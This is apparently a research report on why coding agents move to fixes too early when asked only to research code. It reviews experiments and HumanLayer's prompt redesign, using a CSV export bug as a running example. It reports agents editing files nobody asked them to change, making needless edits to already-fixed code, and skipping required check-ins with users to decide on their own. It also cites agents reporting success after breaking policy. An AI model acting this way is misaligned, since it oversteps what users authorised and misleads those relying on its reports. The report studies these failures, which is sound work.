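The choice of sessions may also raise the rates. Lim and Neo used only sessions in which an agent had written all the committed code. By the time the questions began, the conversation already contained repeated requests for code that the agent had fulfilled. An agent asked a research question at the start of a new session has no such history.

The system prompt, the standing text that a harness puts before the conversation, also differed from that of a real product. The published sessions don't include the original, so the researchers wrote a short substitute. They introduced the agent as Claude Code and told it to use its tools to read and edit files, and to make the smallest change that would fulfil the user's request. They didn't explain what to do when the user hadn't asked for a change. A fuller prompt, or a plan mode, could produce different results.

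All the sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three models tested was a Claude model. Each agent was therefore continuing work that another model had begun, and might have behaved differently if it had been continuing its own. The study also gives no rate for Claude models, which Claude Code users are most likely to use.

On the other hand, the agents showed little sign of noticing that they were being tested. None expressed suspicion in the 300 conversations consisting of questions. When a judge model compared a subset of the continued sessions with real ones, it mistook the continuation for the real session 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the untouched originals of those sessions as real 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

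The judge's verdicts need more caution. A person reviewed ten of the 300 conversations without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only a comment, a Markdown file or a context document, and the reviewer did not think this mattered. Lim and Neo kept the stricter standard because their written rule covered any edit to a file.

After adjusting for how they picked the ten conversations, Lim and Neo estimate that the reviewer would have agreed with 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. The judge flagged 52 of 300 conversations across the three models, or about 17%. By the reviewer's standard, the count would be nearer 29, or about 10%. An estimate from ten conversations is very rough, and applying it to each model separately would be a mistake, since one model may touch up comments more often than another.

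Neither standard is obviously right for a research phase. Changing a comment can't break the export, but it still leaves the developer with an edit they did not ask for. In HumanLayer's workflow, however, the agent is supposed to write its findings into a Markdown file, so whether a Markdown edit is unwanted may depend on the project.

Lim and Neo did not test whether a written rule against editing would reduce edits when the user asked questions. They tested an added rule only in a separate experiment on protected files. A prohibition in CLAUDE.md cut violations there from around 90 in 100 sessions to none for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only to 13 for Kimi K3. The results for the first two models are encouraging, but a rule about particular files is easier to apply than one that depends on whether the user has asked a question or made a request.

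### One question under both methods

The difference between the two studies is clearest when both methods are applied to the same question. Suppose a developer asks how rows get from the database into an exported CSV file, and no earlier instruction authorises a change. The agent could respond in several ways.

| Response | Checklist score | Unauthorised change? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the export correctly and stops | High | No |
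| Explains it correctly and recommends the right fix | High | No |
| Skips the explanation and proposes rewriting the CSV writer | Low, probably edit bias | No |
| Explains it correctly and edits export.py | High | Yes |

The second response is a clear example of an early proposal, but neither method would detect it. Yang and colleagues would give it full marks. The judge in Lim and Neo's study would also pass it, because its instructions allow an answer to contain complete code changes as long as the agent does not apply them. An agent could therefore answer every question with a finished but unapplied patch and still have a measured rate of zero.

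As a rough but usable estimate, three recent models made early edits in 6 to 31% of short question-only conversations, under conditions that probably favoured editing. Excluding harmless edits might cut those rates almost in half. For early proposals, the only evidence is the edit-bias breakdown, which covers poor answers and doesn't separate unrequested fixes from requested fixes that were wrong.

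Early proposals are probably more common than early edits. An agent that edits a file in reply to a question has nearly always decided on a fix first, and many agents that decide on a fix will describe it without applying it. Someone could count early proposals without a new benchmark by rereading the answers to the 500 questions, including the high-scoring answers, setting aside questions that invite a change, and recording how often the remaining answers end with a proposed fix.

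## Why do agents move on to fixes too early?

The plausible causes of early fixes are how AI companies train their models and what the models read during a session: the ticket, the harness's instructions, the developer's question, and the research rule with everything that accumulates around it. Researchers have tested only some of these causes, mostly by studying edits or simple formatting rules, and rarely by studying early proposals.

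### Training on finished repairs

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For a bug, success usually means a patch that passes the tests, so the model gets no reward for explaining the bug well and then stopping. After enough of this training, it may follow the same routine for anything that looks like a bug and finish by writing a patch.

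Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, give this as the likely reason for the needless edits in their experiment. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents still changed it in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness, not counting edits to tests and comments. In 87% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs with needless edits, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, which looks a lot like searching for something to repair.

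A general urge to edit doesn't explain all of the results, though. In another 150 runs, the code contained a wrong or incomplete fix that the agent should have changed. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 71% of these runs, compared with 65% when the fix was correct, so its decision hardly depended on whether the code needed work. Perhaps it often took an existing fix as a sign that the job was done.

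Two other papers also suggest that training is a cause. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents run a fictional company's business software, and the agents almost always reported success, even after breaking company policy. They suggest that training feedback comes mostly from passing tests and working scripts, so the model learns to treat code that runs as a finished task. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) points to the training data instead. Real bug-fix commits often include unrelated restructuring, so a model that learns from them may do the same.

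*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement, lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation, meaning that the model may make decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. The explanation is plausible, since a model that stopped to ask about every ambiguity would finish few long tasks, and it carries some extra weight because Moonshot knows how it trained the model. But neither Moonshot's account nor any of the others includes a comparison with a version of the model trained differently.

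The best evidence that training matters is indirect. In Lim and Neo's question-only sessions, Kimi K3 made unauthorised edits about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same starting sessions and system prompt. Most of that gap presumably comes from the models themselves, but it is unknown which part of their training produced it.

### The ticket as an instruction

The model can infer the desired outcome from a ticket about missing rows, even if the developer only asks how the export works.

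In the baseline version of their experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agent only the text of the issue, without asking it to fix anything. The 35 to 65% figures come from this version, so the text of an issue can be enough to prompt an edit, even when the bug no longer exists. The researchers compare this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Here the agent accepts the bug report's premise that something is broken.

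This is suggestive, but the experiment had no condition without the ticket. The harnesses also supplied their own standing instructions, and most people who give a coding agent a bug report without comment want the bug fixed. A proper test would ask the same research question with and without the ticket in the context window. If the ticket matters much, hiding it from the research agent should reduce early proposals and early edits.

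### Prompts that ask for a finished job

Some harness instructions explicitly push the agent towards an edit. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a full system prompt for the GPT-5 generation of its coding models. In it, OpenAI tells the agent "do not stop at analysis or partial fixes" unless the user pauses or redirects it. OpenAI also writes that every rollout, or run of the agent, "should conclude with a concrete edit or an explicit blocker". Taken literally, this rules out finishing with just an explanation.

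OpenAI's reason for this, given in the guide, is that asking these models for an upfront plan or progress updates can make them stop before the work is complete. An agent that stops after planning has failed a user who wanted a bug fixed overnight. OpenAI also tuned the prompt on internal tests that included "bias for action", but concedes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

The newer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, describes a more cautious model. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait. For developers who don't want this, OpenAI supplies text to add to their prompts, including "Bias towards action, and persist until you've completed the task". Another sample prompt instructs an agent that is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step to carry it out, provided it has authorisation. If the agent misjudges what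 the user authorised, it will make an edit too early when it would otherwise only have proposed one.

Gloaguen and colleagues varied the text around the issue, though they did not test these exact prompts. The table shows how often each version led to needless edits.

| Text added to the issue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
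| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

One sentence asking for an edit raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 24 percentage points. Asking the agent to investigate first did not help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling the agent that changing nothing was an acceptable result produced the large improvement. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made little difference.

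But the same wording made the agents even more likely to leave an existing fix alone when it was wrong. The rate rose from 71% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The prompt's definition of success strongly affects whether an agent edits, but it is not the whole explanation. Agents given Lim and Neo's short system prompt, which had no demand to persist, still made some edits in reply to questions.

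### Questions that sound like requests

People often ask for things indirectly. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) gives the example of "It is cold here", which is literally a remark about temperature but can be a request to turn on the heating. Between colleagues, "Why is this query so slow?" can likewise be a request to speed it up, so someone who replies with a faster query has probably understood the question well.

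On this account, the agent misjudges what the developer wants rather than disregarding it. Kimi K3 may have done this when a user questioned its silent fallback. The developers of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, rewrote their system prompt to address the problem. The prompt now distinguishes "Inquiries", which call for analysis or advice, from "Directives", which call for action. One stated aim is to prevent unintended changes during research.

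Research on indirect requests supports this explanation less than one might expect. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that models were relatively poor at recognising indirect requests because they relied on the literal meaning. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) likewise reports that many models default to literal readings, though some of the strongest come close to human performance on certain tests. A model that takes a question literally should answer it without going on to make a fix.

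But these were conversational tests of models from 2025 or earlier. A coding agent may instead tend to read questions as requests, because most of what users say to it in a session is a request. To test this, researchers could ask developers which questions they would take as requests, then see whether agents edit mainly in response to those. If agents also edit after purely informational questions, such as "how do rows get from the database into the file?", misread politeness is a poor explanation.

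### Long contexts and crowded instructions

Other rules and whatever the agent reads later can make it less likely to follow a research rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested the effect of adding rules by asking five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, it never followed them all, and the other four models did so in at most 2% of essays.

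If Sonnet 5 broke each rule independently and with equal probability, a 24% chance of obeying all 40 rules would mean about a 96.5% chance of obeying any one of them (0.965⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). For 10 rules, the same calculation gives 99.4%. Going from 10 to 40 rules therefore raises the chance of breaking a particular rule from under 1% to about 3.5%. That increase is far too small to explain an agent that regularly ignores its research instruction, unless this instruction is much harder to follow than the average rule.

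Instructions in real agent applications may well be harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a set of tests built from such instructions, including conditional rules and tool descriptions. Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instruction sets completely. The number of rules also tends to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) argues that the reason for a rule gets lost sooner than the rule itself. Presumably, few people want to delete a rule when they no longer know its purpose.

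As a conversation gets longer, agents can also become less likely to obey prohibitions, even while they still follow requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules given at the start. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth, but it included a required incident number every time.

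That decline is the sharpest in the study and shouldn't be generalized to all prohibitions. Mistral also became much worse at avoiding code blocks, but it obeyed the bans on first-person writing and the word "however" in at least 90% of trials. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in the same version of the test. Compliance seems to have fallen for prohibitions that conflict with how models usually write a technical report, so it could also fall for a ban on recommending fixes if recommending them is a similarly strong habit.

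At moderate context lengths, a model can probably still find the research rule but may no longer act on it. The models Eliav tested could retrieve facts almost perfectly from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. Bui reports that, after a long session, the OpenDev agent would stop following an instruction to run the tests after each edit, although the instruction was still in the system prompt. OpenDev now inserts reminders.

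None of these experiments used a rule about phases. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) explicitly leaves out procedures such as "first summarize then analyze", and a procedure like that is close to what a research phase requires. A crowded context also can't explain an early fix made in the first few minutes of a new session with a short prompt.

### Rules that name what they forbid

The instruction "do not suggest a fix" puts the idea of a fix into the agent's context window, so some developers prefer to tell the agent what to do instead, for example "describe the code as it is".

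Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer. The model had to answer without using that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word when it was allowed to. The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

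Naming the forbidden word sometimes made it more likely than it had been without any rule. This happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In most failures, the prohibition made the word less likely, but not by enough. Among the questions most likely to elicit the forbidden word, the prohibition lowered its probability by 90 percentage points in successes and only 19 points in failures.

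If this carries over to coding agents, the strength of the habit matters more than whether the instruction mentions the forbidden thing. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that in programming tasks, models obeyed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual way of writing code, and significantly fewer of those that went against it. Positive rules also seemed easier to follow than negative ones, but the study did not compare positive and negative wordings of the same rule.

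Other results suggest that prohibitions are not especially fragile. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow formatting rules while solving a second task, which hardly reduced their compliance with prohibitions. Two of three models never broke Lim and Neo's ban on editing protected files. Gamage's contrast between prohibitions and requirements is also hard to interpret, because a model that has written the incident number in every reply can copy it from the last one, while avoiding bullet points leaves it nothing to copy.

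Written advice can backfire for other reasons too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that, in several categories of misbehaviour, guidelines encouraging careful, conservative work led to worse results than no guidelines. The suggested reason is that the agent had only coarse, general-purpose tools for making careful changes, and the guidelines disrupted editing habits that had worked reasonably well.

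No one has yet run the obvious experiment of giving some research agents the instruction "describe only what the code does" and others "do not propose fixes", then counting the fixes each group proposes.

### How the causes combine in one ticket

These causes would act together. Suppose a developer pastes in the ticket about missing rows, asks how rows get from the database into an exported file, and adds "describe the code, do not propose fixes". The project's CLAUDE.md file has 40 other rules, and the harness prompt includes an instruction to carry work through to the end.

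The ticket leads the agent to look from the start for code that could lose the last row, so the comparison `len(rows) >= PAGE` in export.py, otherwise one line among many, stands out as a possible cause. By then the agent has read a dozen files since the developer's instruction. It has also reached the point where, in training, the next step was nearly always a patch, and here the patch changes only one character.

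The agent may now write "Root cause" and "Recommended fix" in its research document. Its training and the ticket would be enough to explain that. To edit the file, the agent must also treat the change as part of its job, and the harness prompt's instruction to deliver a finished result matters most at this step. An edit might also be more likely if the developer had asked "why does the last row go missing?", which sounds more like a request for a fix than "how do rows get into the file?"

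Removing one cause may therefore do little to prevent early fixes. An agent that isn't given the ticket could still notice the faulty comparison and offer to fix it, and a shorter CLAUDE.md file would not change what the model learned in training.

### Overlooking a rule and overriding it

An agent that breaks the research rule may have overlooked it, or may have considered it and put something else first. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) calls these instruction omission and instruction override, a distinction it bases on illustrative examples rather than a controlled test. A reminder should do more for an agent that overlooked the rule than for one that treats a finished repair as more important.

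The agent's visible reasoning can sometimes show whether it overlooked a rule or overrode it. If it writes "the user asked for a description only, but this fix is trivial, so I'll apply it", it has overridden the rule. If the reasoning doesn't mention the rule, the cause is harder to determine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 199 records of agent sessions in which none of 1,705 blocks of visible reasoning mentioned guidance from the system prompt twenty turns earlier. This is consistent with overlooking the guidance, but an agent can also follow a rule without mentioning it.

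Rana measured the model's attention to the prohibition and found that it was about the same when the model violated the prohibition as when it followed it. This is evidence against the explanation that the model simply overlooked the prohibition, at least in a prompt of two sentences. But attention in this technical sense shows only where the model draws information from, not how it uses that information.

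Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that agents can fail to notice something and can also notice it but disregard it, although the agents had to notice a fact rather than a rule. Given only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in only about a quarter of the runs where it made needless edits. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, it recognised this in 79.5% of all runs but still edited the code in 34.5%. These add up to 114%, so it must have done both in at least 14% of runs. When told it could leave the code unchanged, it recognised the fixed bug about as often (81%) but edited far less. These figures depend on another model's reading of the records, which was right roughly four times out of five.

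A direct test for the missing-row ticket would run the same session in several versions, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the session | If the agent overlooked the rule | If the agent overrode the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the research rule just before the agent writes its answer | Far fewer early fixes | Little change |
| Remove the demand for a finished result and leave the rule where it was | Little change | Far fewer early fixes |

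The results would probably be less clear-cut than this, because repeating a rule also signals that the developer cares about it. If both changes helped, both failures would probably be present. Asking a copy of the agent what its instructions were, straight after the early fix, would be useful. If it couldn't state the rule, it had lost it, but a correct answer would show only that it could still find the rule when asked.

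### Which causes have the best evidence

The best-supported explanation is that prompts define success as making an edit. Gloaguen and colleagues changed a sentence or two of the prompt, kept the task the same, and saw large differences in how often real coding agents made edits. The main gap in this evidence is that they never told the agents to do research only.

I would rank long and crowded contexts second. Many experiments show that they weaken instructions, but those experiments tested rules about essays and formatting, and the effect on any single rule is often small. I would put training third. Models behave differently under the same prompt, which is good evidence that training matters, but the specific explanation that training rewards finished repairs is still a suggestion, even when it comes from Moonshot. I would put the ticket fourth, because agents do edit when given only a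 ticket, but there is no comparison with agents that weren't given one.

Negative wording ranks fifth. A careful test in one small model found that naming the forbidden word explains only a minority of failures. Misread requests rank last because, although the mechanism is convincing, it has not been tested on coding agents and there is some evidence against it.

This order could differ quite a bit from the order of importance. Outside researchers can easily change a prompt but can't retrain a commercial model, so training would probably have little evidence behind it even if it were the main cause.

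## How well do written instructions hold an agent to one phase?

HumanLayer used a long list of written rules to try to keep research descriptive. It later redesigned the whole workflow because the rules worked for only some users.

### The rules in the research prompt

HumanLayer keeps its prompts in a public GitHub repository, and Dietert gives the folder's address in *Slop is a Skill Issue*. A directory of Claude add-ons credits that repository with a version of *Research Codebase* that opens with the line "YOUR ONLY JOB IS TO DOCUMENT AND EXPLAIN". A copy that someone adapted for Rust follows this line with five prohibitions. It gives no reasons for them, but the CSV export shows what each would keep out of a research document.

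| The agent must not | Exception if the user asks? | Example of what the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest improvements or changes | Yes | "Replace >= with >." |
| Analyse root causes | Yes | "An off-by-one error loses the last row." |
| Propose future enhancements | Yes | "Customers may also want Excel files." |
| Criticise the code or identify problems | No | "A single test with 20 rows is not enough." |
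| Recommend refactoring, optimisation or a new architecture | No | "Move the paging into reports/store.py." |

The first two rules keep untested fixes and diagnoses from reaching the planner. The ban on enhancements keeps the work from growing before anyone has decided its scope. The fourth rule is the broadest, since pointing out a problem often comes close to diagnosing it. Under this rule the agent may write that the only export test uses 20 rows, but not that 20 is too few. The last rule covers advice the agent might give even when it finds nothing wrong, because almost any code could be tidier.

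All five rules deal with early proposals, and none explicitly forbids changing the code. An edit would fall outside the agent's "only job", and the main agent has to limit its subagents to read-only work, but a developer worried about early edits would probably want to add an explicit rule against them. In Lim and Neo's experiment, such a rule stopped two of the three models from editing protected files.

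The same message appears at least eight more times after the list, in phrases such as "documentarians, not critics" and "NO RECOMMENDATIONS". The repetition probably helps, but the agent reads all of it at the start of the session and may then read dozens of files before writing its document. This is why OpenDev's developers insert reminders later in the session.

The prohibitions look like a later addition. The copy of *Research Codebase* adapted for Zed has none of them, and its template has the heading "Architecture Insights" where the stricter version has "Architecture Documentation". This fits Dex's account from 2025, in which research could still cover the potential causes of a problem.

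Even then, some subagents had stricter rules than the main agent. In the definitions that Maki copied, the subagent that analyses code was told not to suggest improvements or make architectural recommendations, while the main agent, which writes the research document, had no rule against either. The subagent that looks for similar code had to evaluate it by noting which approach was preferred. The stricter version extends the prohibitions to the main agent and requires the search for similar code to proceed "without evaluating".

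### A pasted ticket as a request

Three of the five prohibitions lapse if "the user explicitly asks". This exception is sensible, since a developer who wants to know why a row goes missing should get an answer. But developers often start research by pasting in a ticket, and most tickets are requests for change. If the ticket reads "Exported reports sometimes lack their last row. Please find out why and fix it", the agent has some grounds for thinking the user has explicitly asked for a root cause and a fix.

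The developer may have meant the ticket only as background, but nothing in the prompt helps the agent tell background from a request. Other parts of the prompt make the ticket more prominent. The agent must read in full any file the user mentions before doing anything else, and it must copy the user's original query into the research document under "Research Question". It must also think about what "the user might be seeking", and when the user has just pasted in a bug report, the obvious guess is a fix.

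The exceptions also conflict with the other rules. If the developer asks for the cause, the agent is allowed to analyse root causes, but it still may not "identify problems", and the ban on recommendations near the end of the prompt has no exception. The agent can't explain the faulty comparison without breaking a rule, but refusing to explain it would fail the user. Most models would presumably explain it, and most developers would be glad. But the agent would then be deciding for itself which prohibitions count, and it may do the same when nobody has asked for anything.

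A narrower exception might work better. It could say that only a direct question from the developer in the current conversation counts as a request for a diagnosis, and that a ticket never does. HumanLayer went further and hid the ticket from the research agent.

### What went wrong for other teams

In Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, HumanLayer founder Dexter "Dex" Horthy explains the change. Engineers who had spent a lot of time on the workflow did very well with it. When they gave the same prompts to colleagues, the results were inconsistent, and HumanLayer found two main causes.

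The first was in the research. A skilled engineer would break a ticket into specific questions about the code, but most people pasted in the whole ticket. "If you tell the model what you're building, you get opinions," Dex says. The model began to make decisions about the implementation when it should have been describing the code or offering options.

The second was in planning. HumanLayer's original planning prompt has the agent stop three times before it writes the plan, to consult the user about its open questions, the design options and the outline. A guideline further down adds "Don't write the full plan in one shot". According to Dex, the agent skipped these consultations for about half of users and returned a finished plan with every decision already made.

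This failure differs from an early proposal. A planning agent is supposed to propose things, but here the developer lost the chance to choose between proposals. In the export example, the agent might decide on its own not to re-send the incomplete nightly emails, and the developer would find that decision only in a finished plan, if at all.

Dex blames the number of instructions. The planning prompt alone had more than 85, and the harness's prompt, the tool descriptions and the project's context file added more. He cites research in which leading models could consistently follow only about 150 to 200 instructions, so the total may well have exceeded what he calls the instruction budget.

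The number of instructions is probably part of the reason, but I doubt that it alone explains what he saw. Suppose an agent obeys each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would follow all 80 instructions in fewer than 2% of attempts (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017), about as badly as the models in Eliav's essay test. But it would make all three stops in about 86% of planning sessions and miss all three in only one session in 8,000. If half of users lost all three stops at once, the stops must have failed for a shared reason.

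The workaround that users found supports the same conclusion. Adding a single sentence to the request, beginning "Work back and forth with me", made the difference between good and bad results. Dex says he was embarrassed to have to remind enterprise engineers to say "the magic words". The sentence slightly lengthened the instructions, so it cannot have helped by saving room in the budget. It may have helped because it came from the user, or because it was the most recent thing the agent had read.

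The planning prompt also somewhat encouraged the agent to continue without asking for input. It contained a full template for the finished plan, allowed no open questions in that plan, and told the agent to ask only what it "genuinely" could not answer from the code. An agent inclined to finish the job could follow all of these instructions by making the decisions itself.

HumanLayer also withdrew its advice about review. Dex had recommended reading plans instead of code, but after six months the company had to replace large parts of its own system. He now says a plan usually has about as many lines as the code it leads to, so reading the plan saves nothing. The code also sometimes differed from the plan, so the reviewer had to keep both in mind. His new advice is to skip the long plan and read the code.

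### Questions first, then an agent that does not know the goal

The redesigned workflow has seven steps: questions, research, design, structure, plan, worktree (a separate working copy of the project) and implementation. Each step has its own prompt with fewer than 40 instructions. Dietert gives a figure of 38, down from more than 85. The seven prompts together may well contain more instructions than the old ones did, but the agent gets far fewer at a time.

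ZenML's *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026), a summary of a talk by Dex, describes how HumanLayer separates writing research questions from answering them. One agent reads the ticket and writes questions about the code. A second agent, which does the research, starts with an empty context window and answers the questions without knowing what the developer wants to build, so it has much less to form an opinion about. Good engineers had been writing such questions themselves, and HumanLayer now has an agent do it for everyone.

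The separation depends partly on the user. According to HumanLayer's reference guide, the research command reads either one file of questions or a direct query, and skips the file ticket.md "unless you name" it. A developer in a hurry can therefore still give the research agent the ticket by naming it.

After research, another agent writes a design discussion of about 200 lines that covers the current state, the desired end state, patterns in the existing code, decisions already made and open questions. A structure outline of about two pages then sets out the order of the work and how to check each part. Dex wants people to concentrate on these two documents before any code exists, and to read the code afterwards.

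Under the old prompt, the agent had to interrupt its work on the plan to consult the user. In the new workflow, the design discussion is the finished product of its own step and has a section for open questions, so the agent can complete its task by asking them. This change may matter more than the shorter prompts, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that changing what counted as success had a large effect on whether agents edited code.

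Dex had given similar advice before he wrote the long prompts. He told developers building agents not to use a prompt for control flow, the order in which steps run. If the developer already knows the order, a program can start each step, so the model can't skip one. He admits that HumanLayer then ignored this advice and wrote "a giant monolithic 85-instruction prompt".

The workflow has kept changing. In HumanLayer's *Workflow Cheat Sheet*, the default version goes from the structure outline straight to implementation, with no separate plan. In another mode, Oneshot, the agent builds directly from the ticket. This mode is for small, clear tasks, which the cheat sheet puts at about 40% of the total. The agent normally pauses for a manual review between the parts of an implementation, but users can tell it to do everything and check at the end.

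### The missing-row ticket in the new workflow

HumanLayer lists "bugs with an obvious repro" among the tasks for Oneshot. The ticket about exported reports says only that the last row is *sometimes* missing, so nobody can reproduce the bug yet, and the longer workflow is a reasonable choice. The first agent reads the ticket and might write:

```markdown
# Research questions: report export
1. Which parts of the application call the report export?
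2. How do rows get from the database into the file?
3. How does the export split a report into pages, and what
   does it do with the rows in each page?
4. What sizes of report do the tests cover?
```

The second agent sees only this. If all goes well, it produces the research document from the beginning of this report, including the fact that the function drops a row whenever 500 or more come back. It has no complaint about missing rows to explain, so it has less reason to call this a fault. A third agent then gets both the ticket and the research, and puts them together:

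```markdown
# Design discussion: missing last row

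## Current state
export_report() drops a row whenever 500 or more come back,
even on the last page. Reports of 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rows
therefore lose one.

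## Desired end state
Every exported file has as many rows as its report.

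## Decisions made
- Pages stay at 500 rows.

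## Open questions
- Correct the comparison in export_report(), or have
  fetch_rows() return a flag for "more rows to come"?
- Re-send the nightly emails that lacked a row?
```

The developer now decides about the emails before anyone writes a plan or code. With the old planning prompt, that question came up only if the agent happened to ask.

The usefulness of the research depends heavily on the questions. "Why does export.py drop the last row?" would reveal the problem, and the research agent would probably answer with a diagnosis. Questions can also be too neutral. If the first agent had left out question 3, the research might have said only that the function reads rows in pages, and the third agent would have had to find the dropped row. An agent that wrongly suspected the CSV writer might ask four questions about how the program closes files, and the answers could all be accurate without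 helping to fix the bug.

Even with good questions, the research agent may recommend a fix, so the workflow also needs either the written prohibitions or a person who deletes the recommendation.

### How far to trust HumanLayer's account

All of this is a practitioner's testimony. Dex has watched many teams use the workflow, and his unusual frankness about his own mistakes makes him more believable. But HumanLayer sells a product built on the new workflow, and it has published no measurements of how often research documents contained opinions before or after the change.

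Even the main figure is uncertain. Heavybit reports that the agent skipped the consultation for about half of users, while ZenML's summary puts the skipping at about half the time or more. These could be different problems. If the agent always consulted some users and never others, the cause was probably how they phrased their requests or set up their projects. If it consulted everyone about half the time, the cause was closer to chance.

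ZenML also credits the redesign with sustained productivity gains of two to three times, but later on the same page it calls this a target, and Dietert calls it a goal in the slides. HumanLayer also hid the ticket, split up the prompts, added two documents and went back to reading the code, all at the same time. If teams do get better results now, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Instructions in 268 projects

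The best place to look for measurements is context files, where many projects keep their standing instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) that agents made while those versions were in force. The commits came from 268 public repositories whose developers used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

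A language model first extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that the model classified as directly stating a concrete behaviour that would leave evidence in the changed files. "Use camelCase for method names" qualifies because the names are visible in the changed code.

A second model then wrote ten small checking scripts for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits to test them on. Each pair had one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 could be checked because at least one real commit had touched a relevant type of file.

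An instruction's compliance rate is the share of its relevant commits that passed the script. The average across the 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some.

Sparse data explains only part of this split. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their rate had to be either 0 or 100%. But if agents had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction at each relevant commit, an instruction with three such commits would end up at 0 or 100% only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Of the actual instructions with three or more relevant commits, 87.3% were at 0 or 100%.

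Faulty scripts could explain some of the rest. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A script like that would fail nearly every commit, so the agent would appear never to follow the instruction. Other scripts were too lenient and passed any commit in which they detected no violation. The researchers call their figure for non-compliance a floor because of the lenient scripts, but say they can't quantify the net effect of the two kinds of error.

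The scripts also checked whole files rather than just the lines an agent had changed. If a file already contained badly named methods, an agent that corrected a typo in it could fail the naming rule, and fail again the next time it edited the file. The study did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the instruction, many of which would have used camelCase anyway because the surrounding code did.

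So I would take the 59.8% as a rough figure. The split is more informative, even if script errors exaggerate it. It suggests that in a given project a written rule tends either to work or to fail consistently, and a team could find out which by checking a handful of sessions. The team could infer little about the next rule from success with one.

### Differences between categories and agents

The researchers also sorted the instructions by subject. These are some of the larger categories, plus the two most closely related to how an agent organises its work.

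| Category | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Management | 24 | 44.6% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

A rule about research and planning would probably count as development process, which has the lowest average here. This suggests that written phase rules may work poorly, but the evidence is thin. The category includes conventions for commit messages and branches, which have little to do with phases. Only 14 of its 50 instructions had three or more relevant commits, and with so few, the gap between this category and the others was no longer statistically significant. Only the difference between implementation details and testing held up under every check.

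Compliance averaged 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few commits, but its lead over Codex did not. They did not adjust for the kinds of instructions in each agent's files or for differences between the projects. Copilot may have had easier rules to follow, so these numbers are a poor reason to choose one agent over another.

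### What commits cannot show about research

The study's results don't show whether an agent stayed within a research phase, because a commit records only what changed. The scripts had the changed files from before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name, but not the conversation. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter", a clear instruction to run a program that checks code style. The finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. Build-and-run instructions made up 8.8% of the clear, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of those that the researchers might be able to check from files.

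A research phase often produces no commit because the agent reads the code and answers without changing any files. The larger collection of commits behind the study included 3,149 planning commits, but most of them changed no files, so the researchers could not use them.

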